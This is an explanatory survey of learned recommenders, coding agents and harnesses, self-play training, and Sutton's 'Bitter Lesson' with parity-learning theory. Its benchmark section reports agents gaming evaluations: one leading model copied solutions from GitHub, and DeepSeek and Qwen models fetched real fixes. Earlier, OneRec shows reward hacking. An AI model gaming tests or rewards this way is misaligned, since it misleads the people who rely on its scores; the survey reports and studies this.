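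Tests on stored data would not have predicted this result. On pairs of tracks from past sessions, Gryphon-v2 put 59% in the right order and the old ranker put 61%, with each pair weighted by how much the listener's reactions to the two tracks differed. The comparison favoured the old ranker, which had trained on a year of data, while Gryphon-v2 had trained on two weeks. The pairs also came only from tracks that the old system had played, so the test could not show whether Gryphon-v2 would find better ones.

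The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes another week-long test on 5% of Kuaishou's traffic, in which the new version increased app time over the original OneRec by 0.467% on the main app and 0.741% on Lite. Kuaishou also reduced the computation needed to process a viewer's history, which let it train models of up to 8 billion parameters and fit a scaling law, although the live test used a model with 1 billion.

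### What people still decide

OneRec works best when it generates 512 candidates and a second network chooses among them. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls OneRec in this form "a retrieval stage again". Shannon proposed a similar arrangement for chess, in which one part produces options and another evaluates them. As in chess, looking at more options helps. The reward model's average score rose from 0.08 with 8 candidates to 0.34 with 512, though the same model chooses among the candidates, so its score is not independent evidence of better recommendations.

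Gryphon-v2 replaced the service's separate stages with a single network, but kept the same division inside it. One part generates 1,024 semantic IDs and another ranks the matching tracks. Both use the same summary of the listener's history. The ranking part predicts several scores for each track and adds them up with fixed weights, like the hand-made formulas in older recommenders. It learned to predict those scores from a larger ranker, which Yandex had trained separately and which needed too much computation to run for every listener.

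Tencent has been more cautious. *TGR* describes several models that replace the old pipeline "piece by piece". One of them, BARGE, generates 50 code sequences per request and looks up ten items for each, which gives about 480 different candidates. These join candidates from other sources and go through the existing pre-ranking, ranking, blending, filters and business rules. Only about 1% of BARGE's candidates are shown to users, but users click on 9.93% of those, compared with 8.70% for the next-best source. In a two-week test on 6% of traffic, BARGE raised the click-through rate by 0.60% and reading time by 1.70%. Another model, HiGR, generates a whole ordered list at once and can also do the ranking. It raised watch time by 1.22% in one of its three live tests.

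Some recommender systems still use hand-made input features, while others have dropped them. OneRec receives the viewer's age and gender, the last 20 videos she watched, 256 videos she reacted well to, and a compressed history of up to 100,000 videos. The full set of inputs raised the predicted rate of likes by 13% compared with a version that received only the IDs of the 256 videos. The ranker used to train Gryphon-v2 has no hand-made features and uses only the sequence of a listener's past actions.

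The objective has changed least. In one experiment, Kuaishou's engineers rewarded OneRec only for the predicted chance that a viewer would watch a video. Time in the app rose by 1.75%, more than three times the gain of the version they chose to deploy, but people viewed 14% fewer videos. The engineers did not regard this as better recommendation and went back to the merged score, for which people pick the reactions to include and adjust the weights.

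OneRec's developers also found that, without a filter, it showed more videos from "content farms", accounts that repost and clip other people's work. They set a maximum share for such videos and reduced the reward for any beyond it. This lowered the videos' exposure by 9.59% with little effect on viewing time. The rule, which would have been a filter in one stage of the old system, is now a term in the training reward, but people still decided what counts as a content farm and what share of such videos is acceptable.

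People have also added new task breakdowns. Kuaishou tried to make its recommenders reason in words before choosing, as language models do, and found no clear advantage over choosing directly. According to the *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), its engineers then specified four levels of reasoning: what each item is, how items relate, how an interest develops over time, and what to recommend next. They also trained the model on one kind of content at a time before combining the results. With this structure, the model did better on several of the company's benchmarks when it reasoned first than when it answered directly.

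| System | What it learns | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| Tapestry, 1992 | Nothing | Each user's filters |
| GroupLens, 1994 | Which readers agree | The formula for agreement |
| Matrix factorisation, 2000s | Descriptions of viewers and films | Star ratings as the target |
| Wide & Deep, 2016 | Feature weights, and new features in the deep half | Combined features in the wide half |
| YouTube's recommender, 2016 | Descriptions of viewers and videos, and their scores | Two stages, many input features, watch time as the target |
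| OneRec, 2025 | Video codes, candidates, how to merge predicted reactions | Input features, reactions to count, content limits, the split between generating and selecting |
| Gryphon-v2, 2026 | Track codes, candidates, ranking scores | Score weights, the split between generating and ranking |

### A better ranker and a worse retriever

Separately trained models can work against each other, which is one argument for merging stages. But a single model with two jobs can also get better at one and worse at the other. Chen and colleagues found this when they applied reinforcement learning to generative recommenders on five sets of Amazon product reviews. The effect was clearest for office products.

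| Office products | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the top ten (NDCG, which gives more credit for higher places) | 11.59% | 12.55% |
| Customer's next product is in the top 50 | 25.73% | 24.22% |
| Customer's next product is in the top 500 | 52.84% | 47.69% |

The system has improved if it shows its first ten results directly, but if it passes 500 candidates to a ranker, the ranker now has fewer good candidates to choose from. Most published tests measure only the first ten or so places, where this loss doesn't appear.

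The cause is how training treats products that the customer didn't choose next. The model generates 16 candidates for a customer. If the next product in her record is among them, it gets a positive advantage and the other 15 get negative ones, though many of them were reasonable suggestions. Many office customers might plausibly buy black printer ink, for instance, but it is seldom the next thing any one of them buys. The penalties add up, and the ink moves down the recommendation lists of similar customers, including some who were about to buy it.

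Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the training. Without the penalties, the loss of good candidates disappeared, but so did the improvement at the top. With only the penalties, the loss was at least three times as large. They then added a term that preserves the original order of products outside the 16 candidates. On office products, the term recovered 4.4 of the 5.1 percentage points lost in the top 500 and kept the better top ten.

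The effect was much smaller on the other four datasets, with losses in the top 500 of between 0.04 and 1.5 points. Nobody has shown it directly in a live service, though there may be a sign of it in OneRec's tests. When OneRec generated 32 candidates for the reward model to choose from, reinforcement learning added 0.49% to time in the app. With 128 candidates it added 0.38%, and with 512 it added only 0.09%, while watch time fell. A harmless explanation is that a long list already contains most of the good videos, so there is less to gain from moving them up. OneRec's reward model also scores each candidate separately, instead of treating all but one as wrong, which may reduce the problem.

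### Learning from viewers is not self-play

AlphaZero could try different moves from the same position, but a recommender usually has one chance to show a list for each request, as Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *OneRec*, the first paper on the system. Its data therefore never show how the same viewer would have reacted to a different list at that moment.

The reward model is a way around this. It can score any number of videos that nobody has seen, so OneRec can train on its own candidates much as AlphaZero trained on its own games. But unlike the rules of chess, the reward model is only a guess about what people like. When Kuaishou's engineers switched from candidates from an older, fixed copy of OneRec to candidates from the current one, the reward rose by 5.6% but time in the app rose by only 0.04%. The *OneRec Technical Report* attributes the difference to slight "reward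 hacking", in which the system learns to pick videos that the reward model overrates.

For the second version, the engineers used real reactions instead. They counted a video as a success if its watch time, adjusted for its length, was in the top quarter, and as a failure if the viewer pressed "dislike". OneRec was by then answering a quarter of all requests, so they could also test whether learning from reactions to its own recommendations helped. They trained two variants on about the same amount of data, one using only reactions to the old system's recommendations and the other including reactions to OneRec's.

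| Change from the first OneRec, main app | Old system's recommendations only | OneRec's included |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.165% | +0.227% |
| Watch time | +1.054% | +0.648% |
| Videos viewed | −0.901% | +0.716% |
| Comments | −4.982% | +6.392% |

The recommender did better on most measures when it learned from its own choices, though not on watch time. This is the closest these systems come to self-play, because the recommender produces the examples it learns from, and those examples change as it changes. KnightCap is a better comparison than AlphaZero, though, because it learned by playing people on an internet server.

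AlphaZero could play as fast as its computers allowed, but a recommender has to wait for viewers to watch and react, which limits how fast it can learn. Bad experiments also waste real people's time, so a company cannot let a recommender start from random choices. People's tastes change, perhaps partly because of what the recommender shows them, whereas playing a chess position does not change its value.

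### What a company's A/B test can't show

Random assignment makes these tests good evidence that the new system caused the measured change. But the old systems at Kuaishou, Yandex and Tencent already consisted largely of learned models, so the tests mostly compare one arrangement of learned parts with another and don't show that learned recommendation beats hand-written recommendation. The test by He and colleagues of a learned replacement for Kuaishou's hand-made ranking formula bears more directly on that question.

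A test of a whole system also can't show which part caused an improvement. Gryphon-v2 had a new architecture, learned from a stronger ranker and received updates from recent listening every ten minutes. The 1.41% gain is the combined result of these changes, and any of the three may have contributed to it.

The choice of measures matters at least as much. Time in the app is easy to count, but it may rise because a viewer enjoys the videos or because she can't stop scrolling. The Gryphon-v2 test did not measure the variety of artists or how often listeners heard less popular music. It also covered only short-term effects, so it can't show whether people were still pleased with their recommendations a year later.

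Some effects appear only when a system serves everyone. In a test on 5% of traffic, creators of new videos lose at most a small part of their audience, so they have little reason to change what they do. When OneRec's second version answered every request from a separate 1% group, views of new videos with little history fell by 44.7% on the main app, while likes rose by 15%. If that happened across the whole service, some creators might stop uploading, which would leave both groups in any later test with fewer new videos to see.

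Small tests can also understate a gain. Tencent kept a group of users on the old system after it launched BARGE for everyone else, and the benefit grew. One likely reason is that the rankers later in the pipeline had little data on the kinds of items BARGE retrieved, and scored them too low until more viewers had reacted to them.

Outsiders cannot repeat these tests. Only Kuaishou can run a test on Kuaishou's viewers, whereas anyone can download two versions of Stockfish and play them against each other. Companies also have little reason to publish the replacements that failed. Recommenders have no common scale like Elo, either. Kuaishou's 0.54% gain in time spent and Yandex's 1.41% gain in active listeners are improvements over different old systems on different measures, so nobody can say which is larger.

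## Benchmark comparisons of hand-written workflows and trained language-model agents

Language models learn to predict text, and in doing so become fairly good at writing code, planning and reviewing, without anyone writing features for those tasks. But the models of 2023 and 2024 often lost track of long tasks, so people began splitting tasks by hand again, this time in the software around the model rather than inside the model. The best evidence on whether this helped comes from software repair, because tests can check repairs automatically and researchers have varied both the models and the software around them.

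A hand-written task breakdown usually takes the form of a workflow, a fixed series of steps such as finding the right file, writing a change and running the tests. Another form assigns separate roles, such as planner, worker and checker, to copies of a model. MetaGPT, one of the examples in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), turns standard software development procedures into a chain of specialised roles. In both forms, developers decide the order of the work, and the model decides only what to do within its own step. An agent instead chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one.

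### One bug in two designs

The program sqlfluff checks database queries for bad style. One of its rules flags the functions IFNULL and NVL, which should be replaced with COALESCE. The warning used to be the same for both, so a user asked for one that names the function found in the query.

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, present a workflow of that name, which handles such a request in six steps:

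1. The model reads the request and a list of the project's files, and names the files most likely to need a change. A text search adds files whose code resembles the request, and the workflow keeps three.
2. The model sees only the headings of the classes and functions in those files, and picks the relevant ones.
3. It reads their full code and picks the places to edit. The workflow repeats this step to get four sets of places.
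4. For each set the model writes ten patches, or proposed changes, which makes 40.
5. It also writes 40 tests. A suitable test here gives sqlfluff a query with both functions and looks for two different warnings. The workflow discards tests that don't show the fault in the original code, and keeps the most common of the rest.
6. The workflow runs the project's old tests and the new one on every patch, drops those that do worse, and submits the most common patch that remains.

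SWE-agent, also from 2024, instead gives the model commands for searching, reading and editing files, and lets it decide which to use next. Its successor, mini-SWE-agent, has only one tool, the command line. An agent might search the project for "COALESCE", open the file that contains the rule, run sqlfluff on a sample query, edit the code and run the tests. If an old test fails because it checks for the old warning, the agent can read that test and reconsider its edit.

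Unlike an agent, Agentless can't go back and choose different files. If the right file is not among the three chosen in the first step, all 40 patches will probably be wrong, just as a recommender's ranker cannot recommend an item that an earlier stage removed. But in 2024 the agent's freedom was often a disadvantage. A run could take 30 or 40 turns, and Xia and colleagues argued that models were bad at noticing their own mistakes, so one wrong step could spoil the steps after it.

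### Agentless's early lead

Xia and colleagues compared the designs on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of 300 real bug reports and requests from open-source projects. A patch counts as correct if it passes tests hidden from the system.

| System | Model | Solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% | $0.70 |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% | $2.53 |
| SWE-agent | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.0% | $1.62 |

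With the same model, the workflow cost about $2.20 per solved task and the agent about $13.80. Some of the difference in scores may come from the workflow's 40 patches, since SWE-agent submitted the result of a single run. Some commercial systems scored higher, up to 43%, but most of their developers did not publish enough detail to explain why.

Some of the hand-written steps didn't work well. Agentless produced a test that seemed to reproduce the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but only 94 of those tests passed with the developers' real fix. Some of the benchmark's task descriptions were also flawed. Of all the descriptions, 4.3% contained the exact fix, 10% lacked information that the fix required, and 5% suggested a wrong solution.

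As models improved, both agents and workflows scored higher. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that people had checked. GPT-4o still solved far more tasks with the Agentless workflow (38.8%) than with SWE-agent (23.2%). But mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, without anyone adding a repair procedure. *Kimi-Dev* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that under workflows like Agentless, the January 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 solved 49.2% and the May version 57.6%.

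### The same model in different software

By 2026 most comparisons were between harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, including its instructions, its tools and the rules for shortening its history when it gets too long. The main harnesses let the model choose its own steps, so these comparisons test the hand-written support around an agent and don't directly test a fixed workflow like Agentless.

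Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran three models in three harnesses on the same 642 coding tasks.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness hardly mattered for the two stronger models, but for Inkling it mattered about as much as switching to a better model. The task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. Most of the rest was chance variation between runs. The model's share would probably be larger with a wider range of models. Within mini-SWE-agent alone, scores on the 51 hardest tasks ranged from 52.9% for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 88.2% for Kimi K3.

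Most studies in this literature run each combination of model and harness only once, so chance variation is a serious problem. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, and repeated runs with nothing changed as a baseline. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Switching harness also changed 13%, and switching model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37 of these tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

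There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably in part because it stopped when a response hit the length limit, while Claude Code prompted the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent. So the choice of harness can matter a lot for a particular model, but its effect on one model is little guide to its effect on another.

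*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) covers longer work, in which an agent handles successive requests on one project. None of four models scored higher with any of three other harnesses than with mini-SWE-agent.

Harnesses differ more in cost than in pass rate. On 50 command-line tasks, Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found pass rates within 8 points of each other for the same model, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models process) per solved task as the Goose harness. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain part of that gap. Liu and Han calculated costs from one price list per model and found that the most expensive harness cost between 3% and 300% more than the cheapest. Simpler harnesses don't always use fewer tokens. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions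 with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends only 800. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash used more tokens in mini-SWE-agent because it took 141 steps there, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

### Which models need the support

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness whose parts they could remove one at a time. One part was an instruction to write a plan before acting and keep it up to date. Another was a set of ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files; without them, the model had to use the command line. The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved and the cost per task.

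| Model | Planning and tools | Without planning | Command line only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2%, $0.09 | 13.6%, $0.02 | 10.2%, $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0%, $0.34 | 46.6%, $0.25 | 42.4%, $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8%, $2.33 | 67.8%, $3.31 | 69.4%, $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6%, $3.14 | 69.0%, $4.65 | 45.4%, $1.72 |

With the planning instructions, the share of runs that the smallest Nemotron ended before editing anything fell from 69% to 28%. The largest Nemotron solved about as many tasks either way, and planning mainly saved money by cutting repeated checks after the edit. The largest model did better with only the command line, apparently because it could combine several operations in one command.

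Within the Nemotron family, hand-written support helps the weakest model most and can hold back the strongest. This pattern doesn't always hold for other models. With the full set of tools, Mistral's model is about as good as the largest Nemotron, but it lost 23 points without them. On a different benchmark of command-line tasks, it did better without the tools.

### Agents trained by reinforcement learning

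An agent can also be trained by reinforcement learning to choose its steps, with test results as the reward. DeepSWE, a 2025 agent with 32 billion parameters, was trained this way.

As in chess, the reward comes only at the end, often after dozens of steps, and Yang and colleagues note that training often becomes unstable at that length. They therefore first trained Kimi-Dev, a model with 72 billion parameters, on a workflow. It learned to write a patch for files it had already located and a test that fails before the real fix and passes after it. Each task takes a single response, which is marked as a pass or fail on its own. They then used about 5,000 recorded agent runs to adapt the model to work as an agent without a fixed workflow.

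Kimi-Dev solved 60.4% of SWE-bench Verified inside the workflow and 48.6% as an agent. The workflow's extra attempts account for practically the whole gap. It wrote 40 patches and 40 tests per task and used the tests to pick a patch. With one patch and one test per task, it solved 48.0%.

The workflow also helped with training, because it broke a long task with one distant reward into short tasks with quick rewards. KataGo gained in a similar way, learning faster when it also had to predict who would own each point on the board. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) similarly used a simplified Agentless for reinforcement learning, to focus training on writing the patch.

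### Self-play for language models

In these training runs people still supplied the bugs. *Absolute Zero* (2025) also removes the need for people to supply problems. One model invents small programming problems and solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The approach resembles self-play in chess, with the programming language in place of the rules.

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, point out a limit of this approach. Somebody alone with a Python interpreter could learn everything about Python but little of what real software projects contain. Their own system, SSR, therefore sets its problems inside real projects. One model plays two roles:

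- As the bug writer, it works out how to run a project's tests, damages the code, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
- As the solver, it sees the weakened tests and what they used to require, and has to repair the code.

Since the bug writer could produce nonsense, each bug first goes through automatic checks. One check restores each damaged file on its own and rejects the bug unless every restoration makes at least one failing test pass. The full tests then show whether the repair works.

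The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug writer earns the most for bugs that are hard but possible. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, its reward is

1 − 1.8 × s

for any s between 0 and 1. A bug that the solver fixes in one attempt out of four earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, and a bug that it fixes in three out of four earns −0.35. Bugs that it always or never fixes earn −0.8, and bugs that fail the checks earn −1.

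SSR raised its starting model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It also stayed ahead of a version trained in the same projects on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Training only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well, which suggests that new bugs help as the solver improves. Rewarding difficulty added almost nothing over a simple reward for valid bugs.

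Self-play in SSR replaced human bug reports, but people still contributed a lot. AlphaZero started from random play, whereas SSR started with a model that had already learned from human code, and it practised on projects that people had written. The best version also relied on hand-written instructions about what kinds of bugs to make. When Wei and colleagues just asked for a bug, the model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1. It learned more when they told it to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes from the project's history.

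### Notes that helped

Knowledge outside the model can still help a lot. In *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) left one small model unchanged and varied the notes it could read before each task. The tasks came from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. For each task, the model received the ten notes that matched it best.

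| Who wrote the notes | ALFWorld tasks completed | WebShop tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no notes) | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.1% | 24.7% |
| Human volunteers | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| A small model trained to write notes | 54.0% | 42.0% |

Human-written notes doubled the score on household tasks, and the trained model's notes raised it further. In WebShop, notes from the two much larger models lowered performance, which suggests that a strong model can write advice that sounds sensible but doesn't help.

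The note-writer was trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on whether its notes helped. If the model completes 5 of 10 tasks with its existing notes and 6 with a new note added, the new note earns a reward of 0.1 for the improvement. A note that repeats the others earns nothing for improvement, but a second reward gives it credit if it works well alone. A third reward favours details specific to the experience behind the note. Training with only the reward for working alone lowered the ALFWorld score from 54.0% to 37.1%.

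The same notes helped all eight other models that Zhao and colleagues tried, but the one that did best in ALFWorld without notes improved only from 70.9% to 74.4%.

In *From Experiments to Expertise* (Huang, 2026), an agent kept its own notes while using two simulation programs to calculate a magnetic property of iron. On its first attempt, it spent about three hours finding out why the answer was always zero. One program treats the iron as non-magnetic in a later step, without warning, unless the user sets the magnetisation again. The agent wrote this down, and later runs avoided the problem.

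Huang then gave the agent the same task for nickel.

| Notes from the work on iron | Simulation runs | Failed runs | Error against the published value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 7 | About 10% |
| 15, unreviewed | 9 | 5 | Not given here |
| 21, reviewed | 3 | 0 | 1% |

One of the unreviewed notes wrongly recommended an energy setting at which the calculation had not converged, although the result for iron happened to be close to the published value. In a separate review session, the same model checked the note against its own data and official tutorials, and corrected it. When the agent returned to iron, where an old recipe was available, it still copied the bad setting and got errors of 16–23%.

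Each row is a single run, and the reviewed collection was also larger, so the experiment can't show how much the review contributed. It does show that giving a model one fact it hasn't learned can save hours of work. The notes about magnetisation would have been just as useful if a physicist had written them.

Whether such notes count as hand-written depends on how the term is defined. People did not choose their content, and the system can revise them, so they are not hand-written in the way Deep Blue's evaluation function was. Because the system discovered them, they could even count as a success for the computation-based methods that Sutton argued win in the end. But they record knowledge in words that people can read and correct, and people designed the rules for keeping them. Zhao and colleagues limited each note to 100 words and chose how to reward it. Huang's software reminded the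 agent to record its findings, and the agent produced general patterns only when someone asked it to review those findings.

### What a benchmark score can show

Several faults make coding scores a poor guide to small differences. Dan and colleagues had to repair or discard 480 of the 731 tasks in the original SWE-Bench Pro. Many tests checked for something that the instructions didn't mention, or failed because of how the graders had set them up. Agents could also look up the answers. One leading model copied solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, in 351 tasks that it had apparently solved, and it solved only 237 of these once the testers blocked the site. Liu and Han threw out their early runs because the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the real fix in 71% of attempts.

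Weak tests can also hide bad repairs. In *PatchBench*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 11 agents on repairing security flaws. The three best stopped the original crash in over 97% of tasks, but solved only about half when the tests also included related attacks and checks that the program still worked properly.

Repaired benchmarks, by contrast, leave a workflow almost no room to improve the score. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the corrected SWE-Bench Pro. A workflow could still make the work cheaper or easier for a person to check, but a pass rate doesn't measure those benefits.

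When tasks are of intermediate difficulty, the number of tasks limits how small a difference a benchmark can detect. Liu and Han calculate that a test on 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time. Even a test on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, so many published gains from a new harness are too small to trust.

A comparison on one model also can't show whether a workflow's advantage will last. Agentless was well ahead with GPT-4o, but we can't infer from that how it would do with a model from 2026. The better test is to run the same workflow and a plain agent with each new model. Fan and colleagues come closest, using three sizes of one model family, but models also improve in ways other than size.

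Training complicates even that test, because a model can adapt to its harness. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on runs from one harness scored as much as 29 points lower when moved to another. A harness may therefore look valuable only because the model was trained to work in it. Conversely, if a model was trained on the steps of a workflow, as Kimi-Dev was, removing the workflow afterwards may lower its score only slightly, even though the workflow helped produce the skill.

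## Theory: when splitting a task by hand helps learning and when it hurts

Tests on today's models can't show whether a hand-written part will still be worth having when computation is a hundred times cheaper, so we need a more general argument about learning. According to the best-known one, systems eventually do better without such parts. But several mathematical results describe tasks that the usual training methods can't learn unless somebody splits them up first. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they rest on different assumptions about data, computation and what people know.

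### Sutton's argument

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, draws a general claim from 70 years of AI research. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. The cost of computation falls exponentially, so researchers will have far more of it soon after a typical project ends.
2. Most researchers plan as if the amount were fixed, which makes expert knowledge look like the best way to improve a system.
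3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but then progress stalls, and the knowledge can even get in the way of general methods.
4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows.

In the long run, therefore, general methods that use a lot of computation win.

The essay gives four examples. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding, and 20 years later search combined with self-play did the same in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solid shapes, but neural networks replaced these methods.

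Few people dispute the first premise. The argument depends mostly on the third, which Sutton supports with four cases he chose, and built-in knowledge lost in all of them. The writer Michael Nielsen, who describes himself as a non-expert, points to operating systems and pocket calculators, which nobody makes by training a network, and to factoring large numbers, where better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips. If we exclude these examples because they aren't AI problems, then "AI" just means the problems that people couldn't solve by writing out rules, and the lesson becomes true by definition.

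"General" is also a vague term. Sutton accepts that modern vision networks use convolution, but convolution builds in knowledge about pictures, because it assumes that a pattern means the same thing anywhere in the image. Nielsen counts Deep Blue as a hybrid because it had thousands of hand-made chess features. If people decide which methods are "general" only after seeing which ones win, no result could count against the claim that general methods win.

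Sutton also doesn't specify when learned methods will overtake hand-written rules. Nielsen guesses that AlphaZero's method would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997, which seems a safe guess given how much hardware AlphaZero needed. So an engineer with a five-year project can accept Sutton's conclusion and still be right to write rules by hand.

A fairer test would measure how much one piece of built-in knowledge helps at several scales. The result would support Sutton if the benefit shrank to nothing as data and computation grew, and count against him if it persisted. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer on a possible example of a lasting benefit, lattice field theory, which simulates particle physics on a grid. Cranmer says ordinary deep learning is close to hopeless there but works when designers build in the symmetries of the equations. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind added that Sutton's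 lesson applies more where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically.

### Knowledge that people can't write down

A lot of expert knowledge is hard to express. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and observed that people know more than they can tell. You can recognise a friend's face without being able to say what distinguishes it from similar ones. Sutton similarly argues that the contents of minds are too complex for the simple descriptions researchers try to build into their systems. Deep Blue's builders ran into this problem with rooks, when one line in the chess books turned into a long list of conditions.

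A person who can't explain how she recognises a face can still say whose face it is. People can therefore pass on tacit knowledge by labelling examples, without having to state it. Most of the theory in favour of decomposition is about systems in which people choose the parts and supply correct answers for each, and the program learns how to do them. The difficulty of stating tacit knowledge is thus a much stronger objection to hand-written rules than to hand-chosen parts.

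### What fixed stages cost

If a system has three stages and each keeps the right item 90% of the time, the chance that the item survives all three is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

provided that the stages make their mistakes independently. If they all lose the same difficult items, the figure is 90%, and if they never lose the same one, it is 70%. Multi-stage recommenders face this problem.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has made a similar objection to language models, which write one token at a time. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, cite his formula for the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct:

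(1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each token. With an error rate of 1% and 100 tokens, that gives 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can't correct them. A coding agent that runs the tests and goes back to fix its mistake breaks the second assumption, so the formula fits a fixed pipeline better than it fits an agent.

A system can also produce a bad result even when each stage does its own job perfectly. Suppose retrieval is trained to predict clicks, but the service's goal is to maximize minutes watched. One viewer in a hundred clicks on a documentary and watches for an hour, so the documentary averages 0.6 minutes watched per showing. One in five clicks on a short clip and watches for a minute, so the clip averages 0.2. Retrieval scores the clip higher and drops the documentary, so the ranker can't recommend it.

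### Parity, with and without the steps

The standard example on the other side is parity. A program sees a row of bits and has to report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd, without knowing which positions count. Suppose there are eight bits and the secret positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8. For the input

1 0 1 1 1 0 0 1

the bits in those positions are 0, 1, 1 and 1. That makes three ones, so the answer is "odd".

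Suppose the program has found three of the positions but missed position 8. It is right whenever bit 8 is 0 and wrong whenever bit 8 is 1, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. Every other wrong set of positions also scores 50%, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which sets are closer to the right one.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved how weak the training signal is. They measured how much the gradient varies with the choice of secret positions, and showed that this variance is at most

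G² / 2^d

where d is the number of bits and G limits how strongly the network's output responds to its parameters. With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so noise and rounding errors swamp the signal. A bigger network doesn't get around this. In their experiment, a simple network made no progress at about 30 bits.

Supplying intermediate answers during training changes the task. In the example, bits 2 and 3 contain an odd number of ones, and bits 5 and 8 contain an even number. The final answer is "odd" when exactly one of those two results is odd. Each step depends on only two values. With eight bits this doesn't reduce the search, since there are only 70 ways to choose four positions. With 32 bits and 16 secret positions, there are about 600 million ways to choose the positions, but the 15 steps involve only about 11,000 possible pairs in total.

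Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* that a simple network can learn parity from such steps with a number of updates that grows polynomially with the number of bits. Without the steps, gradient descent needs exponentially many updates. They also trained a transformer the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. At 32 bits, it learned parity easily with the steps but had learned nothing after 2 million updates without them.

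An error at one step could spoil the later ones, but Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of an error at each step. If each of the 15 steps fails once in a thousand tries, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time. Errors compound here as they do in a recommender, but this does little harm when each step is accurate enough.

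The model may not need to write the steps down. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) reports that small transformers trained on written-out steps solved parity perfectly from 8 to 256 bits, while those trained on the final answer alone scored 66% at 8 bits and 50% beyond that. A third set of transformers had to answer immediately but was given intermediate targets during training, and 15 of 18 runs succeeded. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the training procedure gradually replaces the written steps with blanks until the network does the whole computation internally. People might therefore need to supply the steps only during training, much as Kimi-Dev learned from a workflow and then worked without one.

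The parity result depends on the learning method. Gaussian elimination, the usual method for solving simultaneous equations, finds the 16 secret positions from a few dozen error-free examples, so the difficulty comes from gradient descent. Wies and colleagues also note that the impossibility proof covers only gradient descent on the full data. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, can learn parity from a specially designed starting point.

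Wies and colleagues also prove, more generally, that with enough intermediate answers a network can efficiently learn any task that a computer can perform in polynomial time. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some of those tasks cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone. But "enough" here means the output of every logic gate in a circuit that solves the task, and anyone who can supply those outputs already has a program for the task. They left open whether a few intermediate answers would give a similar advantage.

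### Examples and computation

The parity results are about how much computation training takes. Seeing the steps gives a much smaller advantage in how many examples training takes.

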